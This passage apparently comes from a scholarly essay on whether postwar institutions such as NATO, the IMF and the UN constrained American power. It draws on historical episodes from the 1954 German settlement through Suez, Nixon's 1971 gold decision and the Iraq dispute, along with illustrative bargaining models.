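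If Byun is right, the United States stayed in Europe more because there was no one to take its place than because of the treaty. The lack of a replacement was still a kind of binding, though no treaty specified it.

### The German settlement of 1954

Rearming West Germany was the hardest case. France proposed a European Defence Community, in which German units would serve in a joint European army, but the French parliament hesitated to ratify it. In December 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that if the plan failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy. He could make this threat because the North Atlantic Treaty did not fix American troop levels. The French parliament rejected the plan anyway, in August 1954.

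The governments agreed on a replacement in London and Paris that autumn. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and regained most of its sovereignty. In return, it promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, accepted a ceiling of twelve army divisions and placed its combat forces under NATO command. It also promised never to use force to reunify Germany. It joined the Western European Union, whose arms control agency could inspect West German factories and depots. The United States, Britain and France kept their rights over Berlin and over a final peace settlement.

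France also wanted to know who would keep troops in Europe to watch the Germans. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent for as long as most of its partners in the Western European Union wanted them there, with exceptions for an emergency overseas or a strain on its finances. The United States was the strongest member of the alliance, and the settlement depended on its staying, but its promise was vaguer. President Eisenhower said it would keep its fair share of the necessary forces in Europe while the threat lasted, but he gave no figure.

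### Empire by invitation

On most of these points, the Europeans had wanted the United States to commit itself further. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an empire by invitation. His *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) argues that American influence expanded more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the war. The Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas, while the United States had influence in most of the world. The difference, at least in western Europe, was that governments had asked the Americans to come.

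In January 1948 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, asked for American support for a western European defence pact. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, a State Department official named Jack Hickerson became convinced that material aid would not be enough without a moral commitment to fight. The Americans first wanted the Europeans to show what they would do for themselves. In March, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty in Brussels, and Bevin and his French counterpart pressed Washington to join them in a larger arrangement. The Senate responded in June with the Vandenberg Resolution, which supported American association with such arrangements "by constitutional process", as American Heritage's *NATO's Nativity* recounts.

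Many citizens of the countries whose governments invited the United States in would not have done so. The Communists were the largest party in France in 1946, and a Communist-Socialist alliance won about 31 per cent of the Italian vote in 1948, when the United States was secretly funding its opponents. The governments that asked for American protection were also frightened and short of money, but they had other options. Sweden stayed out of the alliance, and the United States did not seriously punish it. We can also learn little from the invitations about why the Americans accepted them, since they had their own reasons for wanting western Europe out of Soviet hands.

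### Why there was no NATO in Asia

In Asia the United States mostly made treaties with one country at a time, though the one with Australia and New Zealand had three members. After the treaties of 1951, it signed others with South Korea in 1953 and the Nationalist government on Taiwan in 1954. None of these treaties created a joint command like NATO's, and their promises were also weaker. In most of the treaties, each party agreed to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution.

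Japan's first treaty was especially one-sided. The United States could keep forces in Japan and use them to put down large riots if the Japanese government asked, but it did not explicitly promise to defend the country. Japan could not end the treaty by itself. In 1960 the two governments replaced it with one in which the United States promised to defend Japan and either side could leave after ten years, on a year's notice.

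The political scientist Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2010) that the United States used separate treaties to control its allies. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek on Taiwan both hoped to reconquer the rest of their countries, and either might have started a war that the United States would have had to fight. A small ally with its own separate treaty depended heavily on the United States and had no partners to side with. In June 1953, Rhee tried to wreck the Korean armistice by releasing thousands of prisoners of war. The United States offered him a defence treaty to secure his cooperation, and he agreed to leave his army under an American-led command. Chiang had to promise not to attack the mainland without American agreement.

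Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein, in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), put more weight on identity. American officials saw western Europeans as members of their own community, whom they could trust with a share in decisions. They saw Asians as foreign and often as inferior. Hemmer and Katzenstein don't claim that identity explains everything, but they argue that neither the size of the threat nor the strength of the allies fully explains the difference between the two regions. When the United States joined a multilateral pact for south-east Asia in 1954, it kept its own commitment loose and gave the pact no integrated command.

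Cha's explanation fits Korea and Taiwan very well, because the United States extracted promises from both not to start wars. It explains less well why the United States chose to control West Germany through a multilateral alliance. Identity helps explain that difference, but not the case of Australia and New Zealand, whose people most American officials would have counted as part of their own community. The allies' wishes also mattered. Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines had just fought Japan and did not want to promise to defend it, while Germany's neighbours wanted an organisation that would constrain the Germans.

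The Asian treaties fit the theory of binding poorly. Japan stayed allied with the United States for decades without the shared institutions that are supposed to have reassured western Europe, and the terms of the alliance at first gave it little say.

### France in 1966 and Hungary in 1956

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's integrated command and wanted allied troops and headquarters off its territory. Some American officials wanted to retaliate, but President Johnson refused. The troops left within about a year. NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels and its military command elsewhere in Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty, and French and NATO generals soon agreed on how they might cooperate in a war. France rejoined the command in 2009.

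Ten years earlier, Hungary had tried to leave the Soviet alliance, the Warsaw Pact. During an uprising against Communist rule, the prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced on 1 November 1956 that Hungary was withdrawing and would be neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, some 200,000 fled abroad, and the new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

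NATO and the Warsaw Pact were fairly similar on paper. The Warsaw Treaty of 1955 also let each member decide what help was necessary if an attack came, and its members promised to respect one another's independence. No one could have predicted from the texts how differently the United States and the Soviet Union would treat an ally that wanted to leave.

The comparison is not quite even, however. Soviet leaders decided to invade on 31 October, the day before Nagy's announcement, so they were reacting to the collapse of Communist rule as well as to the threat of losing an ally. De Gaulle left only NATO's military command, and nobody thought France would change sides. The United States never faced a NATO member that wanted to expel its troops and install a Communist government. But in Guatemala, where it suspected Communist influence, it helped overthrow an elected president in 1954. The French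 case still shows that a major European ally could refuse American military leadership and suffer very little for it.

| Institution | Limit on the United States | Escape clause or reserved power |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Rules on changing the dollar's value; others could outvote it on ordinary decisions | Veto over major changes; exit at any time by written notice |
| United Nations | Legal ban on using force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority | Veto over enforcement and over changes to the Charter |
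| Marshall aid | Europeans recommended how to divide the money | Congress set the total each year; American officials had the last word |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Duty to assist an ally under attack; no exit for twenty years | Each member judges what action is necessary; exit on a year's notice since 1969 |
| NATO's integrated command | Joint planning, and American troops in the path of an attack | American supreme commander; the president can withdraw units |
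| German settlement of 1954 | Pledge to keep forces in Europe while the threat lasted | No fixed number of troops |
| Asian treaties | Promises to act against a common danger, though none to Japan until 1960 | Action according to its own constitution; no joint command like NATO's |

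## Were institutions the reason other states went along?

The founding agreements left the United States free to act alone in many of the situations its allies feared most, so the allies may have had other reasons for accepting its power. Scholars have suggested fear of the Soviet Union, the size and remoteness of American power, shared democracy, material benefits, and coercion. Ikenberry accepts that several of these helped. Scholars disagree about whether institutions added anything that these other factors cannot explain.

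### Fear of the Soviet Union

The simplest explanation is that western Europe and Japan needed protection and only the United States could provide it. Charles Glaser (2019) defends a version of this based on Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states ally against the most threatening state rather than the strongest. A state looks more threatening if it is powerful, nearby, well equipped to attack and seems hostile. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but nearer, and western Europeans thought its intentions were much worse.

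On this view, the greater the danger from outside, the more risk a country will accept from its allies. The European allies hosted American troops, and most went without nuclear weapons. Both choices left them more exposed to the United States, but Glaser thinks the Soviet threat made the risk worth taking.

John Mearsheimer, a realist like Waltz, argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that the Soviet threat held NATO together, and that without it the Americans would probably leave Europe and the alliance might not survive. He later argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own.

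An outside enemy explains why the allies wanted American protection, but not why they built such extensive institutions on top of the treaty. Glaser accepts that we need theories of institutions to explain some of these details. NATO's joint planning, for example, let the other members give West Germany more influence as it grew stronger while still keeping watch on its forces. Many earlier alliances had broken up when one member gained power that quickly.

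### Power too great and too distant to balance

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the United States was too far ahead for any coalition to catch it. The gap was still widening. Between 1990 and 1998, the American economy grew by 27 per cent, the European Union's by 15 per cent and Japan's by 9 per cent, according to Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002). Geography also worked against a challenger, because China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have strong neighbours, and any of them that armed heavily against the United States would alarm those neighbours first. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks developed the argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008).

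Distance also makes the leader itself less frightening, because an army that has to cross an ocean would find it hard to conquer anyone. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of great-power alliances and found that coalitions often formed against Europe's strongest land power but much less often against the strongest sea power.

T.V. Paul doubts that the United States was ever too powerful for other states to counter. He argues that in the nuclear age a coalition needs only rough equality with its opponent, and he does not see why China and Russia together could not have achieved it.

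A bigger problem with this explanation is that the allies did more than refrain from resisting. Ikenberry quotes Michael Mastanduno's observation that many countries in Europe and Asia worried less about getting away from the United States than about it drifting away from them. If they had merely given up hope of resisting, they would have been pleased to see the Americans go.

### Shared democracy

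John Owen and Thomas Risse think the other democracies did not balance against the United States because they did not feel threatened by it. In Owen's account, governments run by liberals regard other liberal countries as friendly, however strong those countries are. Risse describes the Atlantic democracies as a community whose members no longer expect to fight one another.

Jervis, Nau and Schweller debated this point in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Henry Nau argued that when countries share standards for using force legitimately, they are not troubled by how much force each of them has. He also argued that if a binding settlement depends on a wide power gap and on the states being democracies, as Ikenberry's theory holds, then those two conditions explain the outcome and the institutions are largely a result of them.

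Randall Schweller replied that one can infer little about what a country wants from the fact that it is a democracy. The United States was a democracy both before the Second World War, when it was isolationist and protectionist, and afterwards, when it promoted free trade and kept troops around the world.

Democracy also did not neatly separate America's partners from its opponents. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, and democratic India stayed non-aligned. In the 1970s, as Paul notes, the United States sided with China and Pakistan against India and the Soviet Union. Democracy may still have made the allies less afraid of the United States. Ikenberry would agree, so the disagreement is about whether that trust needed institutions to support it.

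### Protection and markets

American leadership also gave other states protection and an export market, which might have been reason enough to accept it. American troops reassured neighbours that distrusted one another, so they did not have to arm against each other.

But benefits of this kind create dependence. A country that sells much of its output to one customer has more to lose if that customer turns against it, so it has more reason to want assurance that this won't happen.

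China is also hard to fit into this explanation. It gained a great deal from trade with the United States after 1991 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Yet by 2019, according to Glaser, it had spent more than a decade building forces designed to reduce American military capabilities. He infers that China had held back earlier at least partly because it was weak. Trade may have helped keep friendly countries friendly, but it did not stop China from balancing against the United States as it grew stronger.

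### Coercion and the story told about it

Patrick Porter's *A World Imagined* (2018), published by the Cato Institute, treats the idea of a consensual order as nostalgia. Porter argues that the United States broke or stretched the rules whenever it needed to, rather than binding itself with them. He complains that admirers of the order leave out the Bay of Pigs, the shah of Iran and the Contras, the US-backed rebels in Nicaragua. He calls the United States an imperial power even though it annexed little territory, because it used pressure, subversion and patronage to narrow other governments' choices.

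Most of Porter's examples come from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East, so they are strong evidence against the idea that the whole world consented to American leadership but weaker evidence about France or West Germany. The United States also pressured its closest allies, however. Glaser points out that it sometimes threatened to abandon them or withdraw many of its troops to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. Such a threat is coercive, but it works only against a country that wants the troops to stay, which makes it very different from the Soviet treatment of Hungary.

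David Lake argues that the allies came to regard American authority as legitimate and felt a duty to comply with it. Glaser finds little sign of this duty, since the allies haggled with Washington over nuclear weapons and for decades spent less on defence than it wanted. He thinks ordinary bargaining explains the relationship better. A state that can do without a deal will get terms heavily in its favour without threatening anyone, and the weaker state will accept them because it can't get better ones. An outsider could easily mistake such a deal for legitimate authority.

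### Could institutions have restrained the United States at all?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's history but doubted that institutions could limit a hegemon's power. Institutions, he wrote, "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution controlled by a strong state can bind weaker members but not that state, while an independent institution has no power of its own to restrain it. A hegemon would therefore accept only institutions that it controlled or could safely ignore.

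The Security Council fits Schweller's description well, because the United States could veto any action against itself. But the dilemma holds only if restraint must come from a body strong enough to enforce it. Ikenberry's binding works instead by making an arrangement harmful to break, for example because the state would lose cooperation and disrupt joint commands. An institution with no enforcement power can still cause some of this harm. The World Trade Organization could not overpower the United States, but its rules helped Japan hold out in the car dispute of the 1990s.

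In *Pushing Restraint*, the historian J.M. Roberts (2001) agreed that institutions sometimes reduce what a state can gain from its power, but noted that at other times they do not. He found no explanation in *After Victory* of what makes the difference.

Glaser answers that breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation and makes others less willing to cooperate with it, but that this harm may be tiny compared with what the state could gain, or avoid losing, in a major war. Governments also tend to give later losses less weight than immediate gains. Suppose that breaking an agreement brings a gain of 20 now and a loss of 30 some years later. A government that gives the later loss only 60 per cent of its full weight will count it as 18, less than the gain of 20, and so will break the agreement.

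Weaker states fear domination and abandonment most when the stakes are high, so binding does not remove those fears if it works only in trade disputes and similar quarrels. Schweller cited cases in which the United States ignored its allies' wishes, such as the Kennedy administration's adoption of a new nuclear strategy that they opposed. Glaser thinks these cases matter less, because weaker states chiefly want protection from the dominant power itself.

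Glaser's best historical evidence concerns Germany. Some American officials, including George Kennan, favoured leaving western Europe to deal with the Germans through a purely European organisation. British and French leaders refused because they did not believe such an organisation could restrain a rearmed Germany, and they wanted American power in Europe as well. Glaser concludes that the governments with the most at stake did not trust institutional binding.

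That is a fair reading of what Britain and France wanted, but in the settlement of 1954 they relied on NATO command and arms inspections as well as American power. If institutions had been useless, nobody would have needed to bargain so hard over these terms.

Glaser and Schweller both think the allies accepted American power mainly because they believed American intentions were benign. The United States had little history of conquering other great powers and had long been reluctant to get involved in European security. In Glaser's view, a country that trusts its ally's intentions does not need the ally to be bound.

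But intentions can change with a new government, as Waltz warned, so the allies had to keep learning what the Americans wanted. They learned much of this from how the Americans behaved inside NATO, for example when President Johnson did not punish France for withdrawing its forces from the alliance's command. So institutions may have produced part of the trust that Glaser treats as an alternative to them.

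Robert Jervis made a stronger claim for institutions in his 2002 exchange with Schweller. He agreed that they cannot restrain a major power once its leaders decide to break the rules, but argued that they can change beforehand what those leaders want and what they can do. Officials get used to working through an organisation, interest groups grow up around it, and some options disappear because nobody prepared for them. Jervis thought Germany had no nuclear weapons largely because NATO, including its Nuclear Planning Group, had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. He also doubted that the United States would have given guarantees to eastern Europe in the 1990s if NATO had not already existed.

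Schweller replied that the argument was almost impossible to disprove, because Jervis could always say that states would have broken even more rules without the institutions. He proposed checking how often members break the rules over time. If institutions gradually shape what their members want, violations should become rarer, even when the hegemon is losing its lead. If violations become more common as the hegemon declines, the institutions probably depended on its power all along.

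The evidence since then is mixed. As China has caught up, the United States has attacked some of the institutions it founded, which supports Schweller's view. Most of its allies have kept defending those institutions, which is closer to what Jervis would expect. Jervis had also suggested that institutions changed the United States, the country they were supposed to bind, less than they changed the Europeans, because it was so powerful and geographically isolated.

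### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

The illustrative payoff model shows how each of these explanations could lead to the same decision. Joining the leader's order is worth B − qL, where B is the benefit, q is the chance that the leader later exploits the weaker state, and L is the resulting loss. The first row uses B = 10, L = 60 and q = 30 per cent, and each of the other rows changes one of these numbers. As before, the numbers are invented.

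| Explanation | What changes | Value of joining | Value of resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −8 | 2 | Resist |
| Binding institutions | q falls to 10% | 4 | 2 | Join |
| Trust in a fellow democracy | q falls to 10% | 4 | 2 | Join |
| A distant leader | L falls to 25 | 2.5 | 2 | Join |
| Protection and markets | B rises to 25 | 7 | 2 | Join |
| Soviet threat, hopeless odds or punishment | Resisting falls to −20 | −8 | −20 | Join |

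If resisting is worth −20 instead of 2, the weaker state joins even though q is still 30 per cent and institutions have not lowered it. It would join at any q up to 50 per cent. A historian who saw only the signature on the treaty could not tell this state from one that joined because institutions had reassured it.

The countries would feel differently about it, though. In the last row, the country has only acquiesced and would leave if resisting became easier. Institutions and trust in a fellow democracy are even harder to tell apart, because both lower q by the same amount and leave the country content to stay.

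To tell which explanation is right, we need cases in which one of these numbers changed while the others stayed roughly the same. The Soviet collapse looks like one. If fear of the Soviet Union had made standing alone worth −20, the collapse should have raised that value back towards 2, and allies that still distrusted the United States should have left.

### NATO after 1991

Waltz wrote in 1993 that NATO had years left rather than decades, but in 1999 it admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The National Interest's *Who's Afraid of Mr. Big?* notes that the alliance against revolutionary France, by contrast, was essentially dead by 1822, seven years after Waterloo.

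NATO's survival is good evidence that the Soviet threat, at least in its simple form, was not the whole explanation. But states had reasons besides institutions to keep the alliance. Waltz argued afterwards that the United States had kept NATO to preserve its hold on European foreign and military policy. Some Europeans were also afraid of Germany again. Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand both opposed German unification at first, and American troops had eased that worry before. The Poles and Czechs wanted protection in case Russia recovered.

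Glaser believes realism can explain much of this, but concedes in a footnote that explaining NATO's survival may also require theories of institutions. By 1991 the alliance had headquarters, common procedures and forces that had trained together for decades. Finding new uses for these was far easier than building them again. This supports Ikenberry's claim that institutions become hard to leave, but gives weaker support to his claim that they made American power less frightening, since members might keep a useful organisation whether or not it restrained the United States.

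Finland and Sweden point the other way. Both were wealthy democracies, both had been in NATO's partnership programme since 1994, and both could probably have joined at any time after that. They applied only in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Staying outside had become more dangerous, while NATO's institutions and American democracy were no more reassuring than before. In the model's terms, the value of resisting had fallen. An outside threat can therefore bring countries into an alliance even if its disappearance does not make existing members leave.

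### Alliances without a NATO in Asia

If American power was acceptable because of joint institutions, it should have been less acceptable in Asia, where the United States relied mainly on separate treaties. Yet Japan also stayed with the United States after 1991, reaffirming the alliance in 1996 and agreeing to closer military cooperation in 1997.

Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons also weakens one of Jervis's arguments. He attributed West Germany's restraint partly to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but Japan made the same choice without such a group. Japan had its own reasons, including the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the planning group may still have mattered in West Germany. But a country can accept American nuclear protection without one.

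The Asian case shows that dense multilateral organisations were not necessary for a strong country to accept American leadership. It does not show that institutions were irrelevant, because Japan had a security treaty, a place in the economic organisations and, as Deudney and Ikenberry emphasised, good access to politicians and officials in Washington. Japan also had North Korea and a growing China nearby, so the end of the Soviet threat changed less for it than for western Europe.

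In the Philippines the threat changed. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected, by 12 votes to 11, a treaty that would have let American forces stay at the Subic Bay naval base, and they left the next year. In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claimed. In 1999 the Philippine Senate approved an agreement that let American troops return for exercises. The 1951 defence treaty remained in force throughout, so it cannot explain either decision. Nationalism had much to do with the first, and the Chinese advance is the obvious reason for the second. Like the French withdrawal from NATO's command, the episode shows that an ally could ask American troops to leave without suffering much for it.

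### The quarrel over Iraq

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, and France and Germany joined Russia in opposing the invasion. Their opposition looked like a sign that the allies' acceptance of American primacy was weakening. The three countries did not arm or form an alliance against the United States, so the debate was about whether their diplomacy was a milder kind of balancing, which scholars call soft balancing.

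In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that major powers were soft balancing, using institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and undermine American plans. He warned that hard balancing could follow if the Bush administration continued to act aggressively on its own. Paul agreed that soft balancing was taking place. He thought second-rank powers saw no need for a military alliance because they did not fear that the United States would conquer them, partly because several had nuclear weapons. But they did worry that success in Iraq would encourage the United States to attack other countries. Refusing United Nations approval was an easy way to deny the invasion legitimacy.

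Paul's account of Iraq offers some support for this argument. In early 2003, France and Germany called for more time for weapons inspections, and on 5 March the French, German and Russian foreign ministers promised not to let a resolution authorising force pass. Opponents of the war also held up NATO help for Turkey for several weeks, because they thought it would make war look inevitable. President Chirac sought support from the European Union and from a summit of African countries in Paris.

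In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) found more ordinary reasons for each government's actions. In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the 2002 election, and his advisers told him he needed to win back left-wing voters who opposed war. Turkey's leaders asked parliament to let American troops use Turkish territory. More members voted for the proposal than against it, but nineteen abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. Russia had an oil contract with Iraq worth about $12 billion and hoped to recover some $8 billion in debt.

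France is the most interesting case because Chirac openly said he wanted a multipolar world, meaning one with several centres of power. But France had earlier prepared for a possible part in the war, readying an aircraft carrier and discussing sending 15,000 troops. When Chirac learned in January 2003 that the Americans would invade whatever the inspectors found, he suggested they skip a second Security Council vote and said France would then object but stand aside. The Americans pursued the vote anyway because Tony Blair needed it for domestic political reasons. A government trying to weaken the United States would hardly have prepared to help it invade or offered to stand aside.

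Brooks and Wohlforth distinguish balancing from bargaining. A state that is balancing wants protection from American power itself, so it should relax if the United States weakens or withdraws. A state that is bargaining only wants more say over a policy it dislikes. France's behavior over Iraq fits bargaining better, because France feared that an occupation would increase terrorism, and its veto was one of its few means of influencing the decision.

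In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) went further and argued that soft balancing looks no different from the usual friction between governments. They thought most countries had no reason to balance because American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups.

This is a good objection to calling every diplomatic defeat a form of balancing, but motives are often mixed. Chirac could have disliked the Iraq policy and also wanted to make the next American intervention harder. Soft balancing also predates the dispute over Iraq. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, use the term for Latin American opposition to American intervention between 1898 and 1936. That opposition did not grow into a military alliance against the United States, so even genuine soft balancing need not lead to one.

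Pape's warning has not come true among the allies. France and Germany were repairing relations with the Bush administration before its second term began, and they did not build forces to match the Americans. Russia and China did arm against the United States, but neither had ever accepted its leadership the way western Europe had.

The allies' behaviour is easier to understand if they did not think the invasion of Iraq made an American attack on them any more likely. Schweller and Glaser would attribute this to their confidence in American intentions. Ikenberry could answer that France and Germany had institutions in which to oppose the United States, so they did not need to leave the alliance to be heard. Because they had both this confidence and these institutions, the Iraq dispute cannot show which explanation is right.

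## Could the United States break its commitments when it wanted to?

The United States invaded Iraq over the objections of two major allies, and both remained its allies. It had overridden its partners before, and it has done so again since 2025. These episodes test binding harder than ordinary diplomacy does, because the United States had a lot to gain by ignoring its allies. It usually got its way. Allies seldom retaliated and none changed sides, but several began to reduce their dependence on the United States.

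### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned to take the canal back, and attacked at the end of October. The American government complained that nobody had consulted it, according to CVCE's *Le contexte international*, part of an online archive on European history. Strictly speaking, the United States broke no promise to its allies at Suez, because the North Atlantic Treaty did not cover Egypt and the British and French were defying the United Nations. But Britain and France learned that Washington would use their dependence against them.

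Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that Britain's weak point was the pound. The Bank of England held the pound at $2.80 by selling its dollar reserves, and it assumed that markets would expect a devaluation if those reserves fell below $2 billion. Once the fighting began, investors sold pounds much faster. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, but the Americans wanted all foreign troops out of Egypt. When Britain pleaded for help, US Treasury Secretary George Humphrey replied that he would give it when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

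Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, would have to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen below the floor. On 3 December the cabinet promised to withdraw. Humphrey then astonished his British visitors by proposing that the IMF provide $1.3 billion, with $561 million available at once. The Fund's rules forbade lending to cover a large and sustained flight of capital, which was essentially Britain's problem, but its board approved the loan with only Egypt abstaining. The United States had held back the Fund's help and then released it without using its formal veto.

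Britain and France drew opposite lessons. Anthony Eden resigned as prime minister in January 1957, and his successor, Macmillan, repaired relations with Washington. The French looked to Europe. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was in Paris on the day of the ceasefire. According to a French participant's recollections, published by CVCE (2001), Adenauer said that no European country alone would ever again match the two superpowers, and told his hosts that "Europe will be your revenge". According to the same account, the failure at Suez helped the talks on the Common Market, which six countries agreed to create in March 1957. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traces a lasting division between British and French strategy to the crisis.

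### The end of gold convertibility, 1971

Fifteen years later the United States broke one of its central promises. Other governments had agreed to hold dollars partly because they could exchange them for American gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 they held several times as many dollars as the gold could cover. President Nixon met with his advisers over a weekend in August, and on the 15th he announced on television that he was suspending the exchange. In *Address to the Nation Outlining a New Economic Policy*, Nixon (1971) called the suspension temporary, but the United States never resumed the exchange.

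In the same speech Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. Irwin (2012) describes this as a tactical measure. Nixon wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American goods cheaper abroad, and the surcharge pressed them to do so quickly. The Treasury Secretary, John Connally, told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but your problem". In December the main industrial countries agreed to new exchange rates, with the yen up about 17 per cent against the dollar and the German mark up nearly 14 per cent. Nixon then dropped the surcharge, but he did not resume converting dollars into gold. According to a history from the Cato Institute, fixed rates gave way to floating ones in March 1973.

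The United States got most of what it wanted within four months, and no ally punished it. The allies had no other currency that could replace the dollar, and a collapse in its value would have hurt the governments that held the most dollars. But the United States could no longer have kept its promise to convert dollars to gold for everyone at once. Ghizoni, in *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*, presents the decision as a response to a looming run on U.S. gold as well as to inflation at home.

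The Europeans again responded by organising among themselves. In 1972 the members of the European Community agreed to limit exchange-rate movements between their currencies, an early step towards the euro. Congress reacted too, passing a law in 1974 that allowed presidents to impose an import surcharge for balance-of-payments reasons but capped it at 15 per cent and 150 days.

### The Nicaragua judgment, 1986

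In 1946 the United States agreed to let other countries sue it at the International Court of Justice if they accepted the same obligation. It promised to give six months' notice before ending this arrangement. In early 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours as part of a campaign against the country's left-wing government. Days before Nicaragua sued, the Reagan administration declared that the arrangement no longer covered disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect.

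The Court held the United States to its six months' notice. The administration withdrew from the case, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the House of Representatives voted to give the Contra rebels $100 million. Two days later the judges ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining the harbours and by arming and training the Contras, and that it owed compensation.

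Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Eleven members voted in favour, the United States vetoed the resolution, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. In the General Assembly, 94 countries voted for compliance and three against. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the claim in 1991.

This was the clearest legal failure of binding in the postwar period. The International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States, which used its Security Council veto to make the ruling unenforceable. Yet the episode did little harm to the alliances. Britain and France would not defend the American position, but they had no reason to think the United States would mine their harbours as it had mined Nicaragua's. France had itself stopped accepting the Court's general jurisdiction in 1974, after a case about its nuclear tests.

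### The price of going into Iraq alone

The 2003 invasion of Iraq broke a more important rule, the United Nations Charter's rule on the use of force. The American government argued that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion, but few other governments agreed. The Council did not punish the United States, and in May 2003 it recognised the American and British occupation. NATO began training Iraqi officers the next year.

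The 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait gives some idea of what the Security Council's approval was worth. The Council had authorised that war, and other countries paid about $54 billion of its $61 billion cost. In 2003, without that approval, only Britain, Australia and Poland joined the invasion with significant numbers of troops, and American taxpayers paid nearly all of their country's costs, some $815 billion by 2014. The comparison is rough, since Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had strong reasons of their own to pay in 1991, and most of the later bill came from a long occupation that nobody had planned. But it fits Thompson's argument in *Coercion Through IOs* that strong states seek the Council's approval because other governments and their citizens learn something from it about those states' plans. The Council's members want different things and will not approve just anything, so their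 approval suggests that the strong state's aims are limited.

The United States also lost goodwill. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States fell from about 60 per cent in 2002 to 45 per cent in 2003 and 31 per cent in 2008. It rose to 64 per cent in 2009, after Barack Obama became president. Germans had apparently blamed the Bush administration more than the United States itself.

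### Why weaker states leave the strongest a way out

States bargained over the rules, which would be hard to explain if the rules were worthless. Two formal accounts explain how rules can matter even though the strongest state can ignore them.

In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states with a veto. He showed that the superpower's ability to act alone, or with one ally, helps it win agreements that the other states would have blocked. They give way because they prefer a resolution they dislike to what the superpower would do by itself. But the superpower usually has to settle for less than it wants.

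To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Council can respond to a dangerous government with anything from 0 (nothing) to 100 (full-scale war). The superpower wants 100 and another permanent member wants 20. Each loses a point for every step between the outcome and what it wants, so the other member would rather have nothing done than accept anything above 40. But the superpower can also act alone at 100, though it would lose money and support worth 30 points. Acting alone is then as good for it as a resolution at 70, so it will reject anything weaker. The other member does better to offer 70 than to refuse and get 100.

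| Cost of acting alone | Weakest resolution the superpower accepts | What the other member offers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |

*Invented numbers. The other member is assumed to make the final offer.*

The veto is the same in every row, but it is worth much less to its holder when the superpower can easily act without the Council. Institutions that raise the burden of acting alone from 30 to 60 would move the outcome from 70 to 40. On this account, institutions restrain the leader by making it harder to act alone, even if they can never forbid it.

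Voeten also found that doubt about whether the superpower would act can leave everyone worse off. If the other member wrongly believes the cost is 60, it offers 40, and the superpower goes to war alone. Both would have preferred a resolution at 75.

The Iraq dispute fits the model in 2002 but not in early 2003. In September 2002 President Bush made clear that he might act without the Security Council. In November the Council unanimously passed a resolution giving Iraq a final chance to disarm. The resolution was tougher than France or Russia would have chosen, but it did not automatically authorise an invasion. By early 2003 the French president already expected the Americans to invade, so France was not misjudging American resolve when it threatened its veto.

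Randall Stone, a political scientist who studies the IMF, explains why weaker states might knowingly accept rules that the leader can override. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011) argues that formal rules generally protect the weak, while informal influence mainly serves the powerful. His later summary of the theory, *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013), distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from having attractive alternatives outside an organisation, especially ones that would hurt the other members. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results by bypassing normal procedures, for example by telephoning the head of the organisation.

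Stone argues that a state with good alternatives cannot convincingly promise to obey a rule that would seriously harm its interests, because everyone knows it could leave. A weaker state can make that promise, since leaving would hurt it more. So the members let the leader take temporary control when it cares intensely about an issue, and in return the weaker states get more formal say in ordinary times than their power would earn them.

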